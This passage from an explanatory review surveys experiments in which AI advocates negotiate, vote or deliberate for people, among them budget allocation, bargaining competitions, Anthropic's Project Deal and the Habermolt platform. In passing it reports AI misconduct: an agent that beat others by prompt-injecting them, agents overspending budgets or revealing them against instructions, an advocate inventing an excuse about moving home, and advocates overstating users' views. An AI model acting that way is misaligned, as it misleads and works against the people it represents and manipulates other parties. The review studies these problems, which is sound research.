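Anthis and colleagues also measured whether participants changed their minds by asking them to divide the budget before and after each process. The average participant moved 15.4 percentage points of the budget after direct discussion and 13.9 after an advocate represented them. People seem to reconsider slightly less when an advocate argues for them. Some of the change may be noise, because the experiment had no group that divided the budget twice without either process in between.

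The difference could be larger in ordinary use. Participants followed their advocates' discussions live and paused to rate them. The tenant on the fifth floor would get a one-page summary afterwards, so she would have far fewer chances to come across an argument that changed her mind.

Participants were most excited that advocates could handle technical subjects, somewhat less excited about having a better debater on their side, and less excited still about having a say in more policies. Their biggest worry was manipulation, followed by bias and a loss of diversity in the views represented. Four in five were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the process.

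The main limitation of this experiment is that each participant's counterparts were all AI personas. "Direct discussion" meant three rounds of short messages with four chatbots, which is very different from a meeting with neighbours. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare an advocate with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split, but none of them had tried the human discussion. Participants also had little at stake because the budgets would not affect them. Their ratings do not establish that advocates produced better decisions, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the group's decisions are hard to identify in such a simple task.

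### Advocates that drift from their positions

Discussion is supposed to change minds, so an advocate that never changed its position would be a poor participant. Anthis and colleagues told their advocates that they could adjust the position they argued for if somebody disproved the principal's reasons. The risk is that an advocate changes its position because its underlying model already favors a different one.

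In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found that agents assigned a party's views drifted towards the model's own political leaning. They ran debates among three agents. One played a Republican, another a Democrat, and the third had no assigned politics, so its answers indicated the model's leaning. All three repeatedly rated their views on a scale from 0 to 10. When the third agent leaned towards one party's position, the agent on the other side shifted towards that position. When it had no clear leaning, both partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans drifted towards the model's leaning even when the third agent was absent, so its arguments cannot have been the only cause.

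The reported results come from GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models in the budget experiments, and the agents represented parties rather than individuals. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of interacting agents developed collective biases that none of the agents had alone. Testing each advocate separately before a negotiation might therefore miss such biases.

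The budget experiments show that advocates can keep their assigned positions through a discussion. If every advocate had drifted to its model's default budget, personas would have been no closer to their own group's result than to another's. The 6.2-point difference rules out complete drift, but not partial drift. The near-identical rules in the first experiment might reflect drift, or the personas may have had similar preferences.

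One way to tell drift from persuasion would be to reverse the principals' positions. Suppose an advocate for the lift gives way to an advocate for the insulation. If the better argument won, an advocate that starts out favouring the insulation should not give way to the case for the lift, even when the advocates run on a model with different leanings. If the result changes with the model, the model's leanings are probably affecting it.

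### Standing in for absent voters

Some of the people who have the most to gain from an advocate never take part in collective decisions. In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend some of a city's money. When the Swiss town of Aarau tried it in 2023, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people (about 12 per cent) voted, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). Researchers have simulated what would happen if software voted for the rest, though the simulated software does not negotiate.

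*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that vote repeatedly under rules designed to prevent the same majority from winning every time. Its "Artificial Delegates" are advocates that vote only when the people they represent are absent. One possible use is participatory budgeting in small communities.

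One of these rules, Perpetual Consensus, starts each voter with a weight of 1. The option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Everyone's weight then rises by 1, and the winner's supporters lose a total weight equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. Suppose 14 of 20 households always want one thing and the other 6 always want another. The majority wins the first vote, which leaves each of its households with a weight of about 0.57 (1 + 1 − 20/14) and each minority household with a weight of 2. The minority then wins the second vote by a total weight of 12 to 8.

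This system fails if the rule treats an absent household as supporting nothing, because the charge is then never deducted from that household's weight. After ten missed votes, its weight is 11, although the average weight in the building is still 1. The household could then return and decide the next vote almost alone.

Shah and colleagues' solution is an advocate that predicts what an absent voter would have approved. Every option has scores for five features, such as cost or feasibility. From a person's past votes, the advocate estimates how much weight she gives each feature and how high an option's total must be for her to approve it. In 100 simulations, each with 20 voters and 50 votes, these predictions generally brought inequality of influence and the longest losing streaks close to what they would be if everyone voted. The benefit lasted until people were missing more than about half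 the votes. Although people who rarely vote need an advocate most, they give it too little to learn from.

The test was easy because the simulated voters chose using the same kind of scoring formula that the advocates assumed, plus some random noise. The voters' preferences also never changed. Real residents may change their minds after talking to a neighbour, or approve a playground because a friend proposed it.

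In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models profiles of people who had voted in Aarau or in US national elections, and compared the models' choices with those people's real ballots. They created more than 50,000 simulated voters across 363 voting scenarios. These were digital twins, because nobody had authorised the models to vote.

The twins matched people well when the choice was between two candidates, with an average match of 84.5 per cent in the US elections. On the actual Aarau ballot, which had many projects, the match was only 5.7 per cent. The measure compares how a person and a twin order each pair of options. The match fell most when people's stated project preferences were left out, and much less when their political interests were.

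The collective results were much closer, especially under voting rules that divide money proportionally. One such rule, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports. Suppose ten people have £100 to spend. Six support both a bench and a bicycle rack, which cost £50 each, and four support a £40 flower bed. If the most popular projects win until the money runs out, the bench and the rack use the whole budget. Under equal shares, the six have £60 between them and can afford only one of their projects, while the other four can pay for the flower bed.

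The twins' collective choices matched the people's by about 70 per cent on average under equal shares and a second proportional rule, but by much less when the most popular projects simply won. Equal shares tends to select more projects, which makes agreement easier, but it kept most of its advantage when Majumdar and colleagues limited it to the same number of winners. A town could therefore get a reasonable overall result from twins that represent individuals very poorly, though residents whose twins voted for the wrong projects would have good reason to object.

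The twins' mistakes may also be systematic. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared models with people in a participatory budgeting experiment and found that the models paid more attention to cost. Giving the models personas brought their preferences closer to people's on some topics but made them more self-interested than people were. Park and colleagues' twins had a similar fault in economic games. If every absent resident's advocate voted a little more selfishly than the resident would, projects that mainly help other people could lose votes that the residents would have given them.

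Majumdar and colleagues report that twins were more useful for people likely to abstain than for voters chosen at random. But everyone in the Aarau data had voted, so the team treated voters as abstainers if their survey answers showed low digital skills, low political engagement or distrust of institutions. The 88 per cent of eligible residents who did not vote left no ballots to compare with predictions, and they may differ from reluctant voters in ways that no survey of voters can reveal.

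## Experiments in which agents bargain over money and goods

When two agents haggle over a bicycle, an outsider can calculate how much each side gained. If the seller would have taken £40, the buyer would have paid £80 and they settle on £65, the seller gains £25 and the buyer gains £15. Gains from a policy can't be calculated this way. Whether "lift now, insulation in two years" was a good deal for the woman on the fifth floor depends on what else she could have got and how much she would have minded, and she may not know either. Experiments with money can therefore measure effects that the policy experiments could only estimate from ratings and similarity scores, such as how much people lose by having a weaker advocate.

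In other ways, these experiments are less like a tenants' meeting. Most involve two parties, and either can walk away. The agents can judge what everything is worth from market prices or from payoffs set by the experimenters, so they have little to interpret. They also don't need reasons that neighbours would accept, since a buyer can offer less simply to pay less.

### Reaching a deal and doing well out of it

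*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed mainly in their instructions.

Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, trying out several prompts and watching the resulting agents bargain with one another. They then submitted an agent for a sale they had not seen, of a used table, to test whether their instructions worked for a different item. Before the final they had five days to revise, with a lease negotiation added to the practice cases. The final covered the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Each agent met every other agent, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. Two hundred agents would produce roughly that number if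 each pair met in both roles in all three cases, so some of the 253 entrants probably did not reach the final.

The chair negotiation is only over price, so whatever one side gains the other loses. The lease and the job offer have several terms, so both sides can gain by trading one term for another. For example, a tenant who badly wants to move in early might accept a longer lease if the landlord cares more about the length. Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, how the other agent rated its impression of them, and how few turns they needed. In a separate part of the competition, people bargained with the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those the agents gave.

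To see which styles worked, Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interest). Warm agents reached more deals in all the cases, and in the lease and job cases they also earned more points and created more value. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and did not clearly create more value. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but the two sides together created less value.

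Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 80 of 100 negotiations and earns 50 points from each, while a cold agent reaches 60 deals at 60 points each. The warm agent finishes with 4,000 points and the cold one with 3,600, even though the cold agent earned more per deal.

The risk of losing deals probably explains why these results differ from those of the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, where every discussion ended in a budget and uncooperative advocates did best.

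However, Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random. People who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways, which could explain some of the difference in deals.

The agent with the best combined results had a prompt that made it prepare in writing before negotiating. It had to work out its priorities, the value of each item, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted, and then choose a strategy. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed, and left one of the best impressions in the competition. The agent that claimed the most value made opponents reveal their positions through prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions instead of its principal's. Its opponents' ratings placed it in the bottom 4 per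 cent.

This kind of preparation takes very little computation, and a tenant's advocate could do it too. But the competition's case materials stated each agent's interests, while the advocate would have to fill in the same worksheet from a 15-minute interview with the tenant.

### What a weaker model costs

The competition gave everyone the same model, so it could not show what happens when one side has a better one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the real retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, and the pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

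The team used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. The average price fell by 14 per cent when GPT-3.5 was the seller and by 7 to 8 per cent with two small Qwen models. Weaker buyers lost less, paying 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

The 14 per cent is the fall in the price, although the paper describes it as lost profit, and the loss of profit would be larger. If a shop pays £800 for something and sells it for £1,000, a 14 per cent drop in the selling price cuts its profit from £200 to £60, a loss of 70 per cent. Over the whole experiment, including negotiations that failed, most models made nearly ten times as much profit as GPT-3.5.

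The price comparison also covers only the 39 deals that every pairing completed. Their average price was about $1.4 million, so the result depends largely on which homes were in the sample.

The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. Models buying from a GPT-3.5 seller got average discounts within 2.6 percentage points of each other, while the discounts given by models selling to a GPT-3.5 buyer differed by up to 14.9 points. This may be because few buyers pay more than the retail price, however badly they bargain, whereas a weak seller can go far below it. If so, a poor advocate would do the most harm to people who start with something to lose, such as tenants defending a low rent.

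Some agents also broke their instructions. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, while DeepSeek's models and the newer OpenAI models stayed below 3 per cent. No agent overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so only the people with the least money faced this risk. Seller agents sometimes sold below cost, which the smaller Qwen model did almost a fifth of the time when the buyer had very little to spend.

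Some buyers with budgets above the retail price paid more than that price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. Average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of that gap is probably automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make an affordable deal without a discount. Other buyers kept asking for reductions after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

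The tenant on the fifth floor told her advocate that she could manage about 4 per cent. An ordinary program could block any deal above that figure, so she wouldn't have to rely on the advocate's arithmetic. It would be harder to stop the advocate from treating 4 per cent as the target and accepting it when 3 per cent was available.

These models are all at least a year old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. The advantage of a stronger model also appeared in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a later test with newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings,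 made offers and closed deals on Slack. These agents were personal AI advocates, but without ratification, because they never went back to their principals for approval.

Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every advocate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was the real market, but the employees didn't learn which until the end. In that run the advocates made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

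In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since half the items sold for $12 or less. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

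### Did the people with weaker advocates notice?

Anthropic concluded that they did not. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic also asked everyone to rank the bundles of purchases and sales from the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

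This evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Even if two thirds of all such people would prefer their Opus bundle, a standard test on 28 of them would fail to detect that preference about 60% of the time. The bundles also contained different goods, so someone might reasonably prefer overpaying for a bicycle to getting a bargain on a lamp. The survey does show that the disadvantage was not obvious, even to people who work for an AI company and could see all four results side by side.

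The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than which model the agents used. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic could have missed a modest effect, because it had 69 participants who chose their own instructions. That may explain the apparent conflict with the budget experiments, in which Anthis and colleagues varied cooperativeness at random over thousands of deliberations and found that it clearly mattered.

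The advocates also acted on very little information. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented an excuse for a delay, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Such an invention is harmless in a flea market, but a tenants' committee could mistake an advocate's invented detail about its principal for testimony.

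Participants still liked the service, and 46 per cent said they would pay for something similar. They were volunteers testing their own employer's product.

### Advice, coaching or full delegation

Bargaining among more than two people is closer to a group decision. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a game for three players, each of whom starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. Chips of other colours are worth between 10 cents and a dollar, and each player's values are private. Players take turns proposing a swap, and the other two privately accept or refuse. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals.

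Suppose blue chips are worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben. If Ana gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains $1.50 and he gains $2. But neither knows what a blue chip is worth to the other.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play for money. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, statistical programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent estimates the other players' values from what they accept and refuse, then makes the offer with the best expected gain for itself. For comparison, the team calculated the largest total gain possible without anyone losing, assuming everyone's values were known.

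Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of that maximum, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o reached 62 per cent and people reached 59. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42 to 45 per cent across the versions.

Although people and GPT-4o had similar totals, they bargained differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair but doesn't account for what the chips are worth. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and the other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

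A group of generous agents can do reasonably well because each also receives gifts. One generous agent among hard bargainers would probably lose money, but the experiment could not test this because every group contained only one kind of player. The totals also don't show how the gains were divided, so a group could come close to the maximum with a division far from the Nash bargaining solution.

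In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the game to study how much control people give up. Their agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, achieved about 60 per cent of the possible gain when playing against copies of itself, compared with 54 per cent for human groups in the earlier experiment. The 243 participants each played three games in groups of three, with a different form of help available in each game. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, so using the delegate meant giving up control of only one move at a time.

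The table shows which form of help participants would choose for another game and how each form changed the group's share of the possible gain compared with the earlier groups that had no AI.

| Form of help | Would choose it | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | 2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | 8.4 |
| None | 21% | not applicable |

People preferred the adviser, although only the delegate seemed to help the group much. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control".

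Although the preference is clear, the gain from the delegate is uncertain. After a correction for testing three forms of help at once, its *p*-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison groups came from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to have AI or go without it. The gain is also oddly large, since it would put the delegate groups at about 62 per cent, slightly above groups made up entirely of agents, although delegates made only about half of the proposals.

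Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference between the adviser and the delegate to what they call a human filter. In adviser games, trades that began with an AI proposal created about $3.20 of combined value for the two sides, compared with $2.68 for trades that people proposed unaided. But people asked for the adviser's help with only about half of their proposals, and they changed 29 per cent of the suggestions they received, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Fewer than a third of its users changed an offer after its comments, and users almost never changed a decision to accept or refuse.

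The time limit may explain some of this. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to reply. Anyone using the adviser or the coach had to read, think and type in the time left, while the delegate acted for the player. A tenant who has until Sunday to answer would not have this problem. People's caution may also be sensible outside the game. A one-for-one swap shows a neighbour that you are fair, which matters if you will share a building with her for the next ten years.

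The most interesting and least certain result concerns players in delegate games who never used AI for a proposal. They earned 21.6 per cent more than people in the earlier groups, and slightly more than the players who did use the delegate. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that the delegates made better offers and so improved the game for everyone.

People who ignored the AI adviser did not benefit, although adviser games had about as many accepted AI trades of similar quality. This suggests that good AI offers alone did not cause the gain among players who refused to delegate. The paper acknowledges that these players may just have been better at the game, and their gain was not statistically significant. The experiment gives no sign that delegates exploited people who bargained for themselves, but it does not show that delegation helps those people.

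### Paying into a common fund

In some group decisions, everyone loses if the group fails, whereas people who can't agree in a market can usually keep what they brought. Economists study these decisions with the collective-risk game, first designed as a model of climate policy. Six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, everyone pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, there is a set chance that they all lose everything. A fair share is 2 units per round, which leaves each player with 20.

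Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, tested what happens when people let software play this game for them. The chance of losing everything was 90 per cent. In one version, 90 participants each chose one of five simple programs. Three of the programs paid a fixed amount each round, a fourth paid only if the others had paid little in the previous round, and a fifth paid only if they had paid a lot. In another version, 48 participants set their own program's rules. Groups cooperated more when everyone delegated than when people played for themselves. The benefit was smaller in groups of three people and three programs, and participants tended to assume that programs would contribute less than people.

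These programs could not converse or interpret anything, and the samples were small, with 15 groups for the first version, 8 for the second and 12 groups of people from an earlier experiment for comparison. The result may have come from commitment rather than from the software itself. A person who plays each round can stop paying in round eight because the others have been stingy, but someone who chooses a program at the start gives up that option. In the theory of strategic delegation, commitment is a way to extract more from the other side, but here it seems to have protected the group from members changing their minds. A tenant who can recall her advocate at any moment would lose that protection.

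Language models have their own tendencies when they bargain. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five current models, none of which represented anyone, and varied the chance of disaster from zero to certainty. When that chance is below 50 per cent, a group does best on average by paying nothing. At 10 per cent, for example, players expect to keep 36 units each if they pay nothing and 20 if they pay their fair share.

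Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk, and so nothing to gain by paying. The instructions described the target as one the group "must" reach, but neutral wording made no difference. Under instructions that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk. Several models correctly answered a separate question about which strategy would earn more, but still paid the same amount.

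An advocate with this generous habit would represent a tenant poorly. If the landlord proposed a repair fund for a boiler that was unlikely to fail, the advocate might commit the tenant to an equal share. In contrast, the digital twins that Park and colleagues tested played economic games more selfishly than the people they modelled. The bias seems to depend on the task and the model, so designers have to measure it in each case rather than apply one general correction for generosity or selfishness.

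In groups that mixed models, Huynh and colleagues found that one model's shortfall in the final round often made the group miss its target, although groups that had overpaid could absorb it. For example, if five players pay exactly 20 units and the sixth skips its last payment of 2, the fund reaches 118 and falls short. The model that pays least also does better on average than the others in its group, even when it has hurt them all. If tenants compared results within their building and copied the most successful advocate, the building would gradually fill with low payers. In simulations of one group of six, that kind of copying did favour the lowest contributor, and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population with changing groups, copying favoured the model that paid exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

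### From prices to group decisions

Stronger models probably have an advantage in collective decisions too. They had one when bargaining over houses, second-hand bicycles and, in the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, shares of a policy budget. The trade-off between reaching agreement and getting good terms should also carry over, because it arises wherever talks can fail. Agents are likely to break limits in collective decisions as well, since a model that overlooks a spending cap can overlook a cap on rent.

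The size of these effects may not carry over from sales to group votes. In a sale, every pound that a weak advocate gives away goes to the other side. In a vote among forty households, a weak advocate might make no difference, or its failure to persuade one neighbour might decide the vote against the person it represents. The stakes also differ, because a buyer who dislikes the price can keep her money, while a tenant who is outvoted still has to pay the higher rent.

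The claim that delegation would leave a whole group better off is conjecture. The chip game showed an uncertain gain for groups of three strangers, while the clearer gain in the collective-risk game may depend on commitments that a real tenant could withdraw. In neither game could people argue about what would be fair, which takes up much of any real meeting. There is even less evidence that advocates would help neighbours who refuse to use one.

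A tenant would also find it harder than Anthropic's employees did to tell that her advocate was weak, because she would have only one report, while they had four results to compare, with a price on every item. The committee could help by rerunning the negotiation several times with the same model for every household. If she did much worse in the original negotiation than in the reruns, she would have good grounds to ask for a better advocate before ratifying anything.

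## Trials on a public platform and in a classroom

Habermolt, a platform that Low and Duys built, is open to anyone, and its users can stop using it whenever they like. In the experiments on budgets and bargaining, by contrast, researchers recruited the participants, set the task and decided when it ended. The makers announced Habermolt on Product Hunt, a website where people try out new software, and gave it a lobster theme meant to make it look like a joke. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 advocates in 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per advocate. The users had chosen to try unusual software, and nothing in their lives depended on the results.

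### How Habermolt works

A new user chats with an advocate, which is instructed to keep its messages short, ask one question at a time and avoid interrogating the user. When the user reveals something about their values, the advocate saves it to its memory, a free-text document that it carries into every deliberation. People who already have a personal agent running on OpenClaw software can connect that instead.

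The interview can influence the opinion it is meant to record. Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for children under 15. The parent will lean towards a ban if they have just described their worries about children's mental health, but against it if the advocate asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The user also sets how often the advocate looks for deliberations to join. At each check, the advocate deals with any contributions its user has disapproved of, then reads the list of open deliberations and joins those it judges it has enough information about. The user doesn't have to be present and may not know the deliberation exists. The user can also send the advocate to a particular deliberation, and it will interview them on that topic before it writes anything.

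The advocate's opinion is two to four sentences long. It must state a position in the first sentence and the best reason for it in the second, and it may not use "however" or present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the advocate should say it has no clear position. The advocate can read everyone else's opinions and, if it thinks the existing drafts leave out something important, propose a statement for the whole group. Every advocate ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner.

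Habermolt has no rounds and no automatic finish, so the winner can change at any time. When a new statement arrives, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the result. Advocates can move it up or down at their next check. Starting in the middle protects a popular winner, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased position. Suppose forty tenants' advocates have ranked four drafts, and thirty of them have the current winner in their top two. A forty-first advocate then proposes a fifth draft that everybody would like better. It enters each existing ranking in third place, so it loses to the current winner by 30 to 11 until the other advocates check again and move it up.

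A weekly email warns users of a possible misrepresentation. A language model chooses what goes at the top by comparing every contribution the user hasn't reviewed with the advocate's memory. A link leads to a page where the user can edit the contribution, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. The comparison should catch contributions that differ from the advocate's memory, but it can't catch mistakes in the memory itself.

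### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to one another, but did not ask users whether the opinions were faithful. They used cosine similarity, for which software converts each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the lists, and identical lists score 1.

The 766 opinions that Habermolt's own advocates wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745. The 33 opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, so they were more varied. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

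Habermolt's advocates all ran on one model, but 107 opinions from outside agents, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general default to similar answers on such questions. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had the same tendency.

Advocates with longer memories did not give more distinctive opinions either. The correlation between the length of an advocate's memory and its opinion's similarity to the others was slightly positive, at 0.15. Almost all the advocates in the deliberation with the repeated opening had a memory that Low and colleagues count as substantial, but the threshold is 200 characters, or about two sentences. An advocate would learn nothing about its user's views on AI safety from two sentences about housing. Advocates in that position should have stayed out of the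 deliberation or said that they had no clear position, but many seem to have done neither. The instruction to open with a clear claim may also have made the first sentences more alike than the views behind them.

The comparison has weaknesses. Thirty-three opinions are very few, and they may not come from the same deliberations as the other 766. People who sit through an interview on a topic probably also have more distinctive views about it. Similarity is only a rough guide to fidelity, because if forty tenants all want the lift repaired, faithful opinions will look much the same. Even so, the result is another reason to interview people about the decision at hand.

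### Statements that people recognise and statements they can use

Because Habermolt's advocates both write and rank the candidate statements, Low and colleagues worried that an advocate might write what would win instead of what its user believes. To test this, they took ten deliberations and compared the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods. In the simplest method, which served as the baseline, one language model read all the opinions and wrote a single statement.

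Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each statement in two ways. For representativeness, the judge read the memory and opinion of a user's advocate and decided whether the method's statement or the baseline statement represented that user better. The judge made each comparison twice, with the statements in opposite orders, and the comparison counted only if the verdict stayed the same. The score is the share of counted comparisons that the method won.

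The judge scored each statement's actionability from 1 to 5. A bare principle scores 1. "AI systems should be transparent and accountable" scores 2 because it gives a direction without naming who has to do what. A score of 4 requires a named actor, a specific duty and something like a deadline, and a statement that scores 5 reads like an extract from a law.

The table shows four of the ten methods.

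| Method | Representativeness, GPT judge | Representativeness, Claude judge | Actionability, GPT judge | Actionability, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own procedure | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, counted by a different formula | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, standard prompt (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

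Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. A statement close to everyone's view has to stay general, and one that names an institution and a deadline will lose some people's support. This is plausible, and the GPT judge's scores support it. The judge rated the specific statement by far the most useful, but that statement beat the baseline in only about a quarter of comparisons.

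The Claude judge's scores are only weak evidence that being specific loses support. The specific statement won 87 per cent of comparisons, against 93 per cent for Habermolt's own procedure, and its actionability score was nearly twice as high. A committee that trusted this judge would ask for specifics every time. Low and colleagues correctly point out that the leading methods come in the same order under both judges, but a committee also needs to know how much support it would lose by being specific, and the two judges give very different answers. The averages in the paper's main chart, about 0.78 for Habermolt and 0.57 for the specific statement, hide this difference.

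Both judges compared statements with the advocate's memory and opinion, without asking any person. If the opinions partly reflect the model's default answer, a statement near that default will seem to represent everybody. The scores were also sensitive to the setup. The Claude judge gave 95 per cent of statements a 2 under an earlier version of the actionability scale, and the win rates changed considerably when different models had written the statements being compared. Low and colleagues fixed both problems before the final scoring, but ten deliberations and two judges that disagree this much are not enough evidence to tell whether the trade-off is large.

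The scores did not support the worry about advocates writing to win. Five of the other methods first produced a fixed pool of statements and then selected one. These methods won between 11 and 42 per cent of comparisons, far fewer than Habermolt's procedure won under either judge. But Habermolt's statements had the advantage of weeks of activity, while the alternatives had a single pass.

In their later account, Low and Duys are more critical of their own design, comparing it to a popularity contest that rewards bland statements nobody objects to. They also overstate what the ranking method does when they write that it guarantees a consensus. It guarantees only a winner, and a majority may prefer another text, as in the example of the nine households.

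Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific, but they have not tested this. The group would presumably have to vote again on the rewritten text, since forty tenants who all support "a fair contribution to the lift" may disagree about a specific figure such as 4 per cent.

### Who comes back to correct an advocate

Only 8 of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Low and Duys had treated revision as an afterthought but now consider it the most important part of the design. They think people don't check because the outcome doesn't affect them. If so, a tenant whose rent depended on the result might check far more often, and the low figure would be weak evidence of how people would behave in a real negotiation.

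Users made few corrections. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their advocates what was wrong with a contribution. About half followed an email that flagged risky contributions for review, so the 12 don't represent normal use. Nine exchanges ended with the user saving a new version, and in the other three the user gave up.

Some users thought their advocates had overstated their views. One changed the description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and another changed "always expose" to "generally expose", with exceptions for national security. The instructions may be partly responsible for the overstatement, since they forbid the word "however", which makes qualified views hard to express. Other users wanted to add a position that the advocate had left out, and one couldn't understand what the advocate had written and asked for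 something simpler.

Asking for a rewrite did not always work. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, arguing that central planning had failed in the USSR. The advocate conceded the point about the USSR but kept its conclusion, and the user left. In two of the nine saved versions, the user had to write whole qualifications themselves.

Most of the corrections also updated the advocate's memory, so they should improve its later opinions, but they did not change earlier ones. If an advocate has misunderstood its user in twenty deliberations, she has to find and fix all twenty mistakes herself. This problem grows with the number of deliberations the advocate joins, and the system's main attraction is that it can join a great many.

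Habermolt also records a correction in the same way whether the advocate misrepresented the user's view or the user changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened. Without that information, nobody can tell how accurate the advocates are, or whether reading the group's statement ever persuades anyone.

### A class trains its advocates

At Stanford's business school in 2026, thirty undergraduates built personal advocates and then watched them form a legislature. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which the course's instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes the two class sessions. Unlike Habermolt, the class directly tested how faithfully the advocates represented their students. Before the first session, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that the instructors would later compare these votes with their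 advocates' choices.

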